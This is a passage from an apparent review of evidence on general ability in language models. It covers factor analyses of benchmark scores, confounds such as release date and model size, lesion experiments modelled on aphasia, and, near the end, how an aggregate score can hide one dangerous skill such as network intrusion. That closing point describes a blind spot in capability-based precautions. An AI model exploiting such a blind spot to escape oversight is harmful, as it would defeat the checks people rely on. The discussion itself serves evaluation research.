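Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, analysed newer models. They took the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks from Artificial Analysis, and one factor accounted for 75% of the variance. Every benchmark had a loading above 0.76. They concluded that current benchmarks largely measure the same thing, and built a new benchmark, NeuroCognition, from three tests that neuropsychologists use on patients:

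- *Raven's matrices*, the missing-piece puzzles, made of either shapes or strings of symbols.
- *Spatial Working Memory*, in which it searches boxes for a hidden token. Each time it finds the token, a new one appears in a box that has not held one before, so a good player never returns to a box that cannot contain it.
- *The Wisconsin Card Sorting Test*, in which it matches cards by colour, shape or number. It must work out the rule from being told "right" or "wrong", and the rule changes without warning.

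A language model keeps no memory between turns, so the researchers gave it the full history of its moves in the box and card tests. This removed what people find hardest about the box test. Eleven volunteers scored 0.90 out of 1 from memory and 0.98 with the history in front of them. Several models scored close to zero on the hard picture version even with the full history. GPT-5 scored 0.63 on pictures alone and 0.99 when they came with a text description that added no information about the game.

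The best models matched or beat the volunteers on the text versions of all three tests. Much of what the new tests detect may therefore be a weakness in reading images, which most of the ten benchmarks in the factor analysis would not reveal.

Haznitrama and colleagues offer little evidence for their claim that their tests measure abilities beyond the general factor. They left the three tests out of the factor analysis because only ten models took them. Across those ten, the average NeuroCognition score correlated at 0.86 with the average of 11 ordinary benchmarks, so the battery's overall results mostly match theirs. The picture version of Raven's matrices looks more distinctive, with a correlation of only 0.09, but even with all ten models, that result is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7.

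### One factor for creativity

Creativity is a harder test of generality, because people who write good poems are not always good at inventing gadgets. In *AGC-Bench*, Beaty, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) tested 83 models on 67 existing sets of creative tasks, which they grouped into six areas: brainstorming, problem solving, science and technology, stories, figurative language, and humour. When they averaged each model's results within each area, a single factor accounted for 81.5% of the variance in the six averages.

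Averaging first makes this figure much higher. Suppose all 67 sets correlated at only 0.25. One component would then account for about 26% of the variance in the separate sets. But an average of 11 sets cancels out most of what is specific to each set, so two such averages would correlate at (11 × 0.25) / (1 + 10 × 0.25), or 0.79. One component would account for 82% of the variance between six of these averages, almost exactly what Beaty and colleagues found. Their result shows that the six areas are strongly correlated, but individual creative tasks may be only loosely related.

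The comparison with people is less open to this objection, because people and models did the same five tasks. Skill at one task predicted skill at the others better among models than among people. The creativity factor also correlated at 0.62 with a test of general knowledge and at 0.55 with letter puzzles that require reasoning, so it partly overlaps with other abilities.

### Epoch AI's data and "Claudiness"

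Epoch AI measured rank correlations, which compare only the order of the models, across 17 benchmarks. The median was 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. A model's rank on a coding test therefore predicts its rank on a mathematics test nearly as well as it predicts its rank on another coding test.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports a principal component analysis of the data behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. The first component accounted for about half of the variance, and all the main benchmarks had positive weights of similar size. This share is lower than in the other studies partly because Epoch AI used more numerous and varied benchmarks. Most models lacked scores on some benchmarks, so Epoch AI estimated each missing score from the five most similar results,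 which may make the scores look more orderly than they are.

The second component was only borderline significant. It gave positive weights to tests in which a model acts as an agent, for example by operating a computer or doing office work, and negative weights to tests of vision and very hard mathematics. Epoch AI named it "Claudiness". The five models with the highest scores on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI.

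In people, a second factor might be spatial or verbal ability. Claudiness, the second component among language models, seems more to reflect the priorities of Anthropic, which had concentrated on coding and agents. If Anthropic had put the same effort into vision and coding, the second component would presumably have combined those two. A factor among AI models can therefore reflect how developers spend their money rather than how abilities depend on each other, and this might also be true of the general factor.

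### How release dates create correlations

Psychologists usually compare people of about the same age. If they tested children aged four to sixteen together, shoe size would correlate strongly with vocabulary. AI benchmarks have a similar problem, because newer models are better at almost everything.

Suppose two benchmarks measure unrelated skills, and developers make models better at both every year. Each score is the sum of a trend, which depends only on the model's release date, and a remainder, which is unrelated to the date or the other benchmark. The trend has a variance of 4, and each remainder has a variance of 1.

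1. Each benchmark's scores have a total variance of 4 + 1 = 5.
2. The two benchmarks share only the trend, so their covariance (the variation they have in common) is 4.
3. Their correlation is therefore 4 / 5, or 0.8.
4. Among models released on the same date, the trend is the same for all. Only the unrelated remainders differ, so the correlation is zero.

With ten such benchmarks, the first component would account for 82% of the variance. An analyst who ignored the dates would report a stronger general factor than most of the studies above did, even though being good at one skill gave a model no advantage at any other.

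Epoch AI warns of this effect in its own correlations. One of its measures covers models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and the newer model would outscore the older one on almost any test.

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, measured how much of the general factor comes from time. The data covered 19 models with scores on five benchmarks:

- MMLU, exam questions from many subjects
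- GSM8K, school arithmetic problems
- MATH, competition mathematics
- HumanEval, short programming tasks
- GPQA Diamond, difficult science questions

The first component accounted for 90% of the variance. Krakauer then fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and kept only how far each model was above or below the line. The first component still accounted for 77%, and all ten correlations remained positive, though their average fell from 0.82 to 0.71.

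Release dates therefore explain only part of the correlations. They accounted for 47% of the variance in scores on GSM8K and 72% on GPQA Diamond, which alone would produce a correlation of √(0.47 × 0.72), or 0.58, between the two. With the trend removed, scores on these two benchmarks still correlated at 0.47, the weakest of the ten pairs. Removing a straight-line trend may leave some of the effect of release date if progress sped up or slowed down, but probably not enough to explain correlations this high.

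### Whether the factor is getting weaker

Krakauer also divided the models into four periods and analysed each separately, using the four benchmarks other than GPQA Diamond.

| Models released | Number of models | Average correlation | First component |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
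| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

Krakauer interprets this as the general factor rising and then falling. In 2023, all the companies were doing much the same thing, building larger models and training them on more text. Later they diverged, developing models that reason at length before answering, use tools or specialise in code.

The last figure can't support this explanation. Krakauer shuffled the scores of the seven models from the third period so that the benchmarks were unrelated. The first component still explained at least 64% of the variance in about one shuffle in 20, and with only four models it would do so more often. Krakauer says four models are too few to confirm a second factor.

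The fall from the second period to the third is based on more models. When Krakauer added GPQA Diamond, with seven models in each period, the share fell from 92% to 77%. But these samples are still very small. For a single pair of benchmarks, the difference between a correlation of 0.90 among eight models and one of 0.73 among seven is less than one standard error.

Even a real fall might have happened only because the models came to differ less, which shrinks correlations. Between the two periods, the average score on the five benchmarks rose from 59% to 80%, so some models were running out of room to improve. If a general ability with a variance of 4 replaces the trend in the example with two benchmarks, the correlation is again 0.8. If the strongest models then bunch together so that the variance of general ability falls to 1, and everything else stays the same, the correlation drops to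 0.5. General ability would still affect each model's score as much as before, but the models would differ less in it.

Krakauer also subtracted the first component from every score and found that the residuals had an average correlation of −0.24. The paper concludes that, once the general factor is removed, improvement in one kind of task comes at the expense of another, but the subtraction itself produces almost exactly this figure for any five benchmarks with similar loadings. After we subtract a model's overall level, its strengths and weaknesses must roughly cancel out. If five residuals with a variance of 1 always add up to zero, the variance of their sum, 5 + 20r, is also zero, so the average correlation r must be −0.25.

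After the subtraction, MATH and GPQA Diamond still correlated at +0.59, and GSM8K and HumanEval at +0.53. Krakauer calls the first pair reasoning and the second execution. But the first pair is also harder, and benchmarks can correlate just because their scores level off at about the same point in a model's progress.

### Model size and construct validity

A score has construct validity if it measures the ability (the "construct") that its users think it measures. Kearns explains two conditions that psychologists use to check this. Tests of the same ability should correlate with each other (convergent validity), and they should correlate less with tests of other abilities (discriminant validity). If a mathematics test correlated as well with a history quiz as with a second mathematics test, there would be no reason to say that it measured mathematics in particular.

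By this standard, many benchmark names imply more than the evidence supports. Epoch AI's correlations of 0.79 within categories and 0.68 between them are good evidence of convergent validity but only weak evidence of discriminant validity. Correlations alone also cannot show that the general factor measures an ability rather than something else that good models have in common.

Kearns thinks the factor is mostly a stand-in for model size. A language model's size is its number of parameters, the values adjusted during training, and larger models generally do better. Kearns analysed the scores of 4,395 models on 19 kinds of task from the benchmark BIG-Bench Hard, ranging from detecting sarcasm to tracking objects as people swap them. A standard factor analysis produced one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the variation the tasks shared. Model size accounted for about 47% of the variation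 in that factor.

Kearns then built a statistical model that treated a language model's size as a cause of several abilities and replaced straight-line relationships with S-shaped ones, like the curve in Epoch AI's index. The dominant factor split into three, which accounted for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variation, and Kearns concluded that the original factor was illusory.

Two of the thesis's results count against that conclusion. When Kearns used the S-shaped curves but left size out, the factor split in almost the same way, into 41%, 37% and 14%, so the change of curve must have caused the split. When Kearns removed the effect of size from the raw scores, the average correlation between tasks fell only from 0.64 to 0.48. If all pairs correlated equally, the first component's share would drop from 66% to 51%, which is still higher than the usual figure for people.

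Splitting a factor doesn't necessarily get rid of it. Kearns's method allows the new factors to correlate, so there could still be a general factor above them, as in some theories of g.

Even if size explained the whole factor, the factor would still be real. Size would then be a cause that improves many skills at once, much as good nutrition might raise children's scores on many tests. Size is not itself an ability, but it might well give a larger model a more general ability.

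### Related models, shared training and narrow tests

Statisticians usually assume that the members of a sample are independent, but many language models are modified versions of a few originals. Suppose two companies each release a model, and the models' scores on two unrelated tests differ by chance. There is an even chance that the same model is ahead on both. If it is, and hobbyists then make 50 slightly different versions of each model, an analyst who compares all 100 versions may find a very strong positive correlation between the tests, even though the sample has only two independent cases.

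Ilić and Gignac removed models with similar names or scores, and their results hardly changed whether they kept 2,415 models, 1,599 or 591. This makes it less likely that near-copies created their factor, but the remaining models may still not be independent, because two models with different names can descend from the same original. Kearns kept nearly all the models on a later version of the same leaderboard, so the number of independent models in that sample is probably much smaller than 4,395. Companies may also publish only the models that do well in their own tests, which leaves out some models with uneven abilities.

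Krakauer notes that models from different companies learn from overlapping collections of internet text, and that laboratories improve their models with known benchmarks in mind. Both can produce correlations between test scores without a general ability. For example, a company with enough staff and money may prepare its model separately for mathematics, coding and science tests, while a smaller company does little preparation for any of them. The first company's model will then score higher on all three.

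Nine of Ilić and Gignac's 12 tests came from one benchmark, MMLU, and their three tests of specialised knowledge correlated with each other at 0.98 or more. None of the 12 measured spatial ability, short-term memory or speed. Ilić and Gignac accept that this choice of tests probably inflated the general factor somewhat, and give that as a reason for not calling the factor "artificial general intelligence".

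The result can depend heavily on the choice of benchmarks. In Krakauer's data, the first component's share fell from 90% to about 62% when the analysis included a sixth benchmark, a harder version of MMLU. Only nine models had scores on all six, so the change of models may also have contributed. Among models with scores on both tests, this harder knowledge test correlated at just 0.04 with HumanEval, the programming test.

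The remaining objection is that a factor among models, like g in people, describes a group and need not describe how any one model's skills depend on each other. This would be true even with a perfect sample and a very broad set of tests. Fast typists tend to make fewer mistakes because they have had more practice, but a typist who tries to go faster will usually make more. Similarly, models that are good at coding may tend to be good at mathematics, but training one model more on coding might leave its mathematics unchanged or even make it worse.

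### How well the factor predicts new tests

Defenders of a general factor can reply that it would be a strange coincidence if such a summary kept predicting results on tests that weren't used to make it. Kearns reports that Yangjun Ruan and colleagues made such predictions in 2024, using 77 models and seven benchmarks. The first principal component accounted for about 80% of the variance, and the first three for 97%. Using these three components and the results of weaker models, Ruan's team predicted how stronger models would do on complex tasks outside the seven benchmarks. The predictions were more accurate than ones based on model size or training compute.

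Kearns ran a similar test on the 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard. For each task, the analysis estimated every model's abilities from the other 18. It then used the lowest-scoring 80% of models to work out how those abilities related to scores on that task, and predicted the scores of the top 20%. The average squared error, on a transformed scale, was 3.56 for predictions from size alone, 1.47 for Ruan's method and 1.16 for Kearns's. The difference between the last two could easily be due to chance, but both predicted scores far better than size did.

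This is good evidence that scores on other tasks contain information that a model's size does not, which is further evidence against treating the general factor as just a stand-in for size. It doesn't test a single factor alone, because both methods used five numbers per model, but in Ruan's method the first of the five always accounted for at least 73% of the variance. Ho and colleagues successfully predicted METR's time horizons from one capability value, which supports the same conclusion.

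The error varied widely between tasks, which the average doesn't show. With Kearns's method, it was 0.08 for questions about a table of penguins, a task that closely resembles another in the set. It was 4.8 for puzzles about who is telling the truth, and 5.9 for working out when a person could have been somewhere. A general score can therefore predict results on most new tests well and still be badly wrong about a few.

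All these predictions are also about familiar kinds of tests and models. If developers have always improved many skills together, a general score will predict results on a new benchmark well as long as they keep doing so. It may fail for the first model whose developer improves some skills without the others.

### Deep and contingent explanations

Epoch AI describes two possible worlds that would produce much the same benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability determines how well a model does at seemingly unrelated tasks. Developers can only raise that one ability, and doing so makes the model better at everything. In the "contingent" world, a model can have many separate abilities, and developers must do completely different work to improve each one. Scores still rise together because customers want models that can do many things, so developers work on all of these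 abilities.

An invented example shows how two skills could correlate perfectly even if the link between them is contingent. Four developers spend money on both skills, and each unit of money adds one point to the skill it is spent on and nothing to the other.

| Developer | Total spending | Skill 1 | Skill 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| B | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| C | 60 | 30 | 30 |
| D | 30 | 30 | 0 |

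Across the first three developers' models, the two skills have a correlation of +1, and a single number describes each model exactly. Developer D spends half as much as C but puts it all into the first skill, and its model matches C's on that skill. D's model averages 15, so the pattern in the other three would predict a score of 15 on each skill. The first three results gave no indication that such a model was possible.

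AI systems have shown both narrow and broad abilities. Epoch AI mentions AlphaGo, which played the board game Go better than any person but could do nothing else. Early large language models learned only to predict the next word of ordinary web text, yet they soon beat specialised systems at many language tasks.

Epoch AI regards Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's work on coding and agents did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. It sees stronger evidence in how much developers spend on specialised training material, such as simulated workplaces for particular industries. Developers would have less reason to buy this material for each field if practice in one improved all the others. But the spending isn't conclusive evidence, because specialised practice might still turn out to improve other skills.

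Epoch AI suggests testing whether a benchmark of an unusual skill, with questions that models have not seen, correlates with general capability. The correlation should appear in the deep world but not in the contingent world, where no developer would have worked on that skill. However, outsiders don't know what was in the training data, so they can't be sure what counts as unusual. Benchmarks also attract more attention when the best models do badly on them, which could make unusual skills seem less related to general capability than they are.

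The creativity tests come fairly close to this proposal, since few companies can have worked hard on most of the 67 sets of tasks. Their correlation of 0.62 with general knowledge favours the deep explanation. But the 83 models came out over about two years and varied greatly in size, and Beaty and colleagues do not report the correlation with both release date and size held constant. Among the 42 models whose size was public, size correlated with the creativity score at 0.69. The picture version of Raven's matrices, with its correlation of 0.09, favours the contingent explanation, although very few models took it.

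A more direct test than comparing many models would be to train copies of one model on different skills, then measure every skill in each copy. If the deep explanation is right, training a copy on coding should improve its mathematics, biology and every other skill about as much as training on those skills directly would. If the contingent explanation is right, each copy should improve only at the skill it was trained on. The truth is probably in between, with training on coding helping mathematics a good deal and humour hardly at all.

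The answer affects whether a model could have one dangerous skill without being generally capable. In a purely deep world, developer D could not exist, because the money spent on the first skill would have raised the second as well. A model that was very good at breaking into computer networks would then be very good at most other things and have a high aggregate score. The more contingent the real world is, the more easily a developer could produce a model that is very good at breaking into networks but has an ordinary aggregate score, by spending money on that one skill.

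## What happens when parts of a language model are disabled

Researchers can study how one model's skills depend on each other by disabling parts of the model and checking which skills it loses. This is more direct than comparing many models, which cannot show those dependencies within any single model. Researchers took both the method and a hypothesis about the results from the study of brain injury.

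### A hypothesis from patients with aphasia

People with global aphasia can no longer speak or understand more than a few words. Yet some can still play chess, do arithmetic and reason about cause and effect, according to Mahowald, Blank and colleagues (2024) in *Dissociating Language and Thought in Large Language Models*. Consistent with this, brain scans of healthy people show that the regions that respond to written or spoken sentences do not respond to arithmetic, logic or computer code.

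Mahowald and colleagues distinguish two kinds of competence. Formal linguistic competence is command of the language, such as knowing to say "the dogs in my bedroom are asleep", not "is asleep". Functional linguistic competence is the ability to use language to do things in the world, which also requires reasoning, factual knowledge and an understanding of other people. In 2024 they judged that language models had nearly human formal competence in English but patchy functional competence. Models have become much better at reasoning since then.

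Some researchers have suggested that a language model might need separate mechanisms to master grammar and reasoning, as people seem to have. If models have developed such mechanisms, disabling parts of them should produce a double dissociation, in which damage to one mechanism impairs grammar but spares reasoning, and damage to the other does the reverse.

### How researchers make a lesion

Most language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. Each layer has attention heads, which bring in information from earlier words, and a feed-forward network, which then works on each word separately. Some models replace the feed-forward network with many smaller ones, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each word.

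A typical lesion experiment has four steps.

1. Choose some units, which may be single neurons, attention heads, feed-forward layers or experts.
2. Set their output to zero whenever the model runs, and leave everything else alone.
3. Retest the model on the skill of interest and on at least one other skill.
4. Restore the units, disable the same number at random, and test again.

Comparing a targeted lesion with a random one matters because almost any damage might lower a score a little. In *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (2025), disabling 5,228 neurons chosen for their role in grammar, about 1.1% of the total, changed the grammatical category of the next predicted word in 41.2% of cases, compared with 3.6% when the same number of random neurons were disabled. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025), disabling the 1% of units most responsive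 to a grammatical rule lowered accuracy by 7.61% on average, compared with 1.68% for random lesions.

Those comparisons show that the chosen units matter for grammar. They don't show a dissociation, because disabling units that every skill depends on would produce the same result, so researchers also have to test a skill that they expect the lesion to spare.

### Choosing units with a localizer

The localizer method chooses units the way neuroscientists find the brain's language regions, by comparing activity during two closely matched tasks. To find units for theory of mind (working out what other people believe or want), researchers use stories about false beliefs. In one, Tom leaves his keys in a bowl, Mia moves them to a drawer while he is out, and the model has to say where Tom will look. The control stories involve outdated information, such as a printed bus timetable that is no longer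 correct, but nobody's beliefs. Researchers record every unit's activity on both sets of stories and select the units with the largest difference, usually the top 1%.

Badr AlKhamissi and colleagues applied this method to language models and found units that mattered for language, but results for reasoning were mixed. Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, then tested it on 11 language models and five models that also handle images. For theory of mind they used the story method, and for mathematics they compared hard with easy arithmetic. In each model they zeroed the most responsive 1% of units, the least responsive 1%, or a random 1%.

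The lesions produced neither a single nor a double dissociation. Disabling the most responsive units did not lower scores significantly more than the control lesions did. On one mathematics benchmark, disabling the least responsive units did the most harm. On all three theory of mind benchmarks, disabling the "mathematics" units did more harm than disabling the "theory of mind" units.

The localizers may have been too crude, since the one for theory of mind used only ten stories of each kind. A more basic problem is that a unit can respond strongly to a task without contributing to the answer. Similarly, a speedometer needle rises when a car goes faster, but removing the needle would not slow the car.

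Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026), in *On Emergent Social World Models*, used much larger sets of stories, with 100 new ones for each condition, and disabled units in 20 models. They tested whether theory of mind shares units with pragmatics, the ability to understand what a speaker means beyond the literal words, as with irony. Disabling the theory of mind units lowered scores on both, by more than disabling the least responsive units did. Scores on basic language tests did not clearly drop.

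This is at most a weak single dissociation. Tsvilodub and colleagues predicted that pragmatics would suffer more than basic language, but the difference was too uncertain to confirm this. A clear drop on one test and an unclear drop on another do not establish that the drops differ. In the models where the researchers checked, the lesions also harmed the ability to track objects in a story about as much as they harmed theory of mind. The shared units may therefore do something more general than reasoning about minds.

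### Artificial aphasias

Other researchers have tried to reproduce patients' language disorders in models. People with Broca's aphasia speak haltingly and ungrammatically but understand fairly well, while people with Wernicke's aphasia speak fluently but make little sense. If separate lesions in one model produced these two patterns, that would be good evidence that grammar and meaning depend on different parts of the model.

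The largest experiment is by Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*. They damaged five small models of about a billion parameters, one component in one layer at a time, by setting 25%, 50%, 75% or all of the component's weights (connection strengths) to zero. Another AI model then checked 112,426 answers for 21 symptoms of aphasia.

Damaging attention had similar effects to damaging feed-forward networks. At least one symptom appeared in 56.8% of answers after attention damage and 59.4% after feed-forward damage. Unclear meaning was 2.2 percentage points more common after feed-forward damage, and straying off topic was 1.6 points more common. Roll and colleagues add that attention damage had relatively more effect on fluency and word sounds.

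That second half of the pattern must be very small. The distance between the two symptom profiles (the square root of the summed squared differences) was 3.73 points. Six symptoms that were more common after feed-forward damage account for almost all of that distance, so no other symptom can have differed by more than about 0.8 points. The experiment therefore found a slight difference in profile but neither kind of dissociation.

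The damaged models did not closely resemble patients either. Their meaning was unclear in 14.4% of answers, compared with 45.2% of the human samples. They got stuck repeating themselves in 43.4% of answers, compared with 10.9% of the human samples. *Artificial Aphasias* did find that problems with grammar and meaning were most common after damage to early layers, and problems with fluency and word sounds after damage to layers somewhat past the middle.

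In *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model made of experts would break down more selectively. They compared OLMoE, which has 64 experts in each of its 16 layers, with OLMo, a conventional dense model of the same depth trained on the same text. They first disabled OLMoE's experts one at a time to see which grammatical skills each affected, and did the same with groups of neurons in OLMo. To find the units linked to each disorder, they trained copies of the models on transcripts from patients and identified which units contributed most to the learning. They then disabled up to 2% of the units in the original models, or about 20 of OLMoE's 1,024 experts.

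Targeted lesions did more harm than random ones of the same size. The "Broca" and "Wernicke" lesions were equally harmful in the dense model, but the "Wernicke" lesion was worse in OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model. Wang and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the two disorders overlap in the dense model and are more separate in OLMoE.

However, the experiment measured harm with the Aphasia Quotient, a clinical score that adds up results for speech, comprehension, repetition and naming. This total cannot reveal a double dissociation, because poor speech and poor comprehension can lower it by the same amount. A gap between the two quotients could simply mean that one lesion was more severe. The experiment therefore establishes neither kind of dissociation. The test of single experts provides better evidence for separation in OLMoE, because the units linked to the two disorders affected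 more distinct sets of grammatical skills in OLMoE than in OLMo.

*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) shows how easily a search can produce a convincing symptom. The study disabled attention heads until a program trained on patients' speech classified the model's retelling of Cinderella, or its instructions for making a sandwich, as the intended type of aphasia. This worked in 54 of 66 attempts across 11 models. But for the same model and task, the Broca and Wernicke lesions shared a median of 54% of the heads in the smaller lesion. On new prompts, the lesioned models' language was worse in general, but only one of 184 answers showed the intended type of aphasia. The lesions had caused broad damage that happened to look specific in the answer used to find them, so this was neither kind of dissociation.

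Another comparison with patients gave a more orderly result. In *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients — and Where They Don't*, Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026) added random noise to a model's weights as it named 175 pictures, and compared its answers with those of 88 patients. Because the model has no stage that assembles words from speech sounds, they expected it to make errors of meaning, such as "dog" for "cat", on the same pictures as the patients, but not errors of sound, such as "mat" for "cat".

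For six of the eight types of response, including correct answers, the model's results matched the patients' from picture to picture, with correlations of 0.32 to 0.50. The other two types, invented words unrelated to the target and errors like "mat", did not match, with correlations of about 0.1. These results do not show a single or double dissociation between the model's own skills, because Yang and colleagues did not compare lesions that spared different skills.

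### A double dissociation in larger models

The most direct test of Mahowald and colleagues' hypothesis before 2026 had mixed results. In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) looked for the "circuit" behind each of ten tasks in five models. A circuit is the smallest set of connections that lets a model do a task when everything else is disabled. Circuits for formal tasks overlapped little with those for functional tasks, but circuits for different formal tasks also overlapped little with each other, so there was no sign of a single language system.

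Yet when Hanna and colleagues tested each circuit on the other tasks, formal circuits did better on other formal tasks than on functional ones, and functional circuits did better on other functional tasks. This is a partial double dissociation, though the test measured what each circuit can do alone rather than what the rest of the model loses without it.

In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) found a much clearer separation. They tested six models of 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks in four domains: language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), reasoning about the physical world, and social reasoning.

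Instead of using a localizer, they estimated how much each neuron affected the answer. Each problem came in two versions with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. For each neuron, they calculated:

estimated effect = (activity in version 2 − activity in version 1) × sensitivity

Sensitivity is how much the model's preference for one answer over the other changes when a neuron's activity changes slightly. If its activity is 2 in one version and 5 in the other, and each unit of activity shifts the preference by 0.1, the neuron's estimated effect is 0.3. Han and colleagues selected the top 0.1% of neurons for each task. Two tasks from the same domain shared 12.9% of these neurons on average, and two from different domains shared 3.0%.

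They then disabled the neurons selected for one task by replacing each neuron's activity with its value from the other version of the problem, and tested the models on the other tasks.

| Neurons disabled | Loss of accuracy on other tasks in the same domain | Loss of accuracy in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
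| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

Lesions to language neurons caused grammatical errors but mostly spared reasoning, while lesions to physical reasoning neurons led to wrong conclusions in well-formed sentences. This is a double dissociation. Performance in each domain also fell far more when its own neurons were disabled than when another domain's were, so the lesions cannot differ only in overall severity.

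Tasks in the same domain tend to use similar words, so the neurons might only reflect vocabulary. Han and colleagues checked this with GPT-2, a 2019 model that can represent the meanings of words but did no better than chance on the reasoning tasks. GPT-2 showed a division between language and everything else, but not between the three kinds of reasoning. Some losses within domains may still be large because the tasks were nearly the same, such as arithmetic problems written in different formats.

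The method can also miss a component that is essential to all 46 tasks. A neuron that behaves identically for 86 + 15 and 86 + 16 gets an estimated effect of exactly zero, even if the model can't do any arithmetic without it. Localizers have the same weakness, because they also subtract whatever two tasks have in common. Han and colleagues' result is good evidence that these models have some specialised parts, but not that they lack a general one.

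### Reading and writing

Some patients lose the ability to read but can still write, while others can read but not write. In *Reading Without a Reader*, Saldaña Ulloa (2026) tried three times to find the same double dissociation in small language models, but withdrew the resulting measures because none was valid.

In the first attempt, a model counted as reading correctly if it gave the right word a higher probability than one wrong word, and as writing correctly if it gave the right word the highest probability of all. When each answer is a single token (the unit of text a model predicts), any model that meets the writing test also meets the reading test, so no model could write correctly and fail to read, whatever was going on inside it.

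Saldaña Ulloa then disabled one attention head, attention layer or feed-forward layer at a time and compared the damage to the two skills. A few lesions did far more damage than the rest. Each index was meant to show which skill had suffered more, but because of these few lesions it mostly measured how large the damage was, with correlations between −0.88 and −0.97. Using ranks instead of raw scores removed this problem, but then no single lesion could pass the statistical test.

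The third attempt tested whether damage to reading and damage to writing were correlated across lesions. The correlations were 0.22 to 0.48, but the two scores were calculated partly from the same quantity. Let a be the log-probability of the right word, b that of the competitor and c that of the model's top choice.

reading score = a − b
writing score = a − c

The writing and reading scores both depend on *a*, so a lesion that lowers *a* by 2 and leaves *b* and *c* unchanged lowers both scores by 2. Changes in *a* alone accounted for 96% of the variation in damage to writing and 57% of the variation in damage to reading. With *a* removed, the correlation between damage to writing and damage to reading fell to 0.13, barely distinguishable from chance.

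The project therefore found neither kind of dissociation, but it did not show that reading and writing are inseparable. Saldaña Ulloa found that the numerical codes the models use for incoming and outgoing words are related but not identical, so some separation is still possible.

### Unnatural states and spare parts

A unit's output is rarely zero in normal use, so setting it to zero can put the model in a state that never occurred in training. Hanna and colleagues point out that performance may then fall because of this unusual state, not because the model has lost what the unit did. Comparing the result with the effect of disabling the same number of random units only partly controls for this. Researchers often choose units because they are very active, and zeroing a unit whose activity is usually 5 disturbs the model much more than zeroing one whose activity is usually 0.1.

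Researchers can instead replace a unit's output with its average, or with its value from another prompt. Roll and colleagues got similar results when they replaced weights with their averages, and Han and colleagues got similar results with all three methods of disabling neurons. The objection therefore matters little for those two experiments, but more for Jamaa's and Tsvilodub's, which relied on zeroing.

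Lesion experiments can also miss a real separation between skills, because a model may store the same skill in many places. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) reports that disabling a single unit that signals a grammatical feature has almost no effect on the model's predictions, since many other units carry the same feature. The rest of a network may also compensate for damage, which *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models* (2026) calls self-repair. When Roll and colleagues disabled parts of single layers in a model with 7 billion parameters, they detected no symptoms, and they had to damage several layers at once to produce any.

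Two skills might use the same units in different combinations. Disabling those units would harm both skills, even though each relied on a different pattern of activity. *Language Impairment as a Lens* supports this idea. Adding a pattern typical of one kind of aphasia to undamaged models produced the intended type in 67 of 153 answers to new prompts, compared with one of 139 for lesions of the same models. The negative results from localizers are therefore weak evidence that mathematics and theory of mind are inseparable.

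### Separate parts and skills that rise together

Even a perfect double dissociation within one model would not show whether the two skills vary independently across models. If each new version of a model had more neurons for mathematics and more for coding, a lesion could remove either skill without the other, but a single number would still predict both across versions.

A language model can use separate parts for different domains and still perform about equally well across them. Han and colleagues' models relied on largely different neurons for each domain, yet their average accuracy ranged only from 81% in physical reasoning to 85% in language. The double dissociation in these models is therefore compatible with the strong general factor that other researchers have found in benchmark scores.

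Two skills may be correlated across models because they depend on the same parts. Tsvilodub and colleagues found a correlation of 0.68 between scores on theory of mind and pragmatics across 48 undamaged models, and their lesion experiments suggest that the two skills share units. But larger models did better at both, so the correlation might have been high even without shared units.

Lesions also show only what happens when researchers disable parts of a trained model, which doesn't establish whether a model could learn one skill without the others. A model might need broad knowledge of language and computers to learn how to break into networks, even if a separate set of neurons carried out the skill afterwards. Lesion experiments are therefore more useful for judging whether developers could remove hazardous knowledge from a capable model than for judging whether someone could build a model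 with one dangerous skill and otherwise ordinary abilities.

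## How an average can hide a skill, and how to detect it

If a developer can build a model with one dangerous skill and otherwise ordinary abilities, people who look only at its aggregate score may not notice the skill. The worry can take the form of an argument:

1. A model's skill at something dangerous, such as breaking into computer networks, can rise while its aggregate score stays almost the same.
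2. People use the aggregate score to decide which models need precautions.
3. So a dangerous model can go without precautions because nobody has noticed that it is dangerous.

The argument applies only to people who don't test every model directly for the dangerous skill. They need to know how much the skill can change without changing the average score. Only experiments can show whether dangerous skills change this way in current models, but simple arithmetic shows how they could.

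### Dilution

A change in one test score barely moves an average of many tests. Suppose the aggregate is a plain average of 40 tests, and a model's score on one of them, a hacking test, rises from 20% to 80%. The average rises by 60 / 40, or 1.5 points. It would have risen just as much if the model had improved by 1.5 points on every test, which would be far less worrying.

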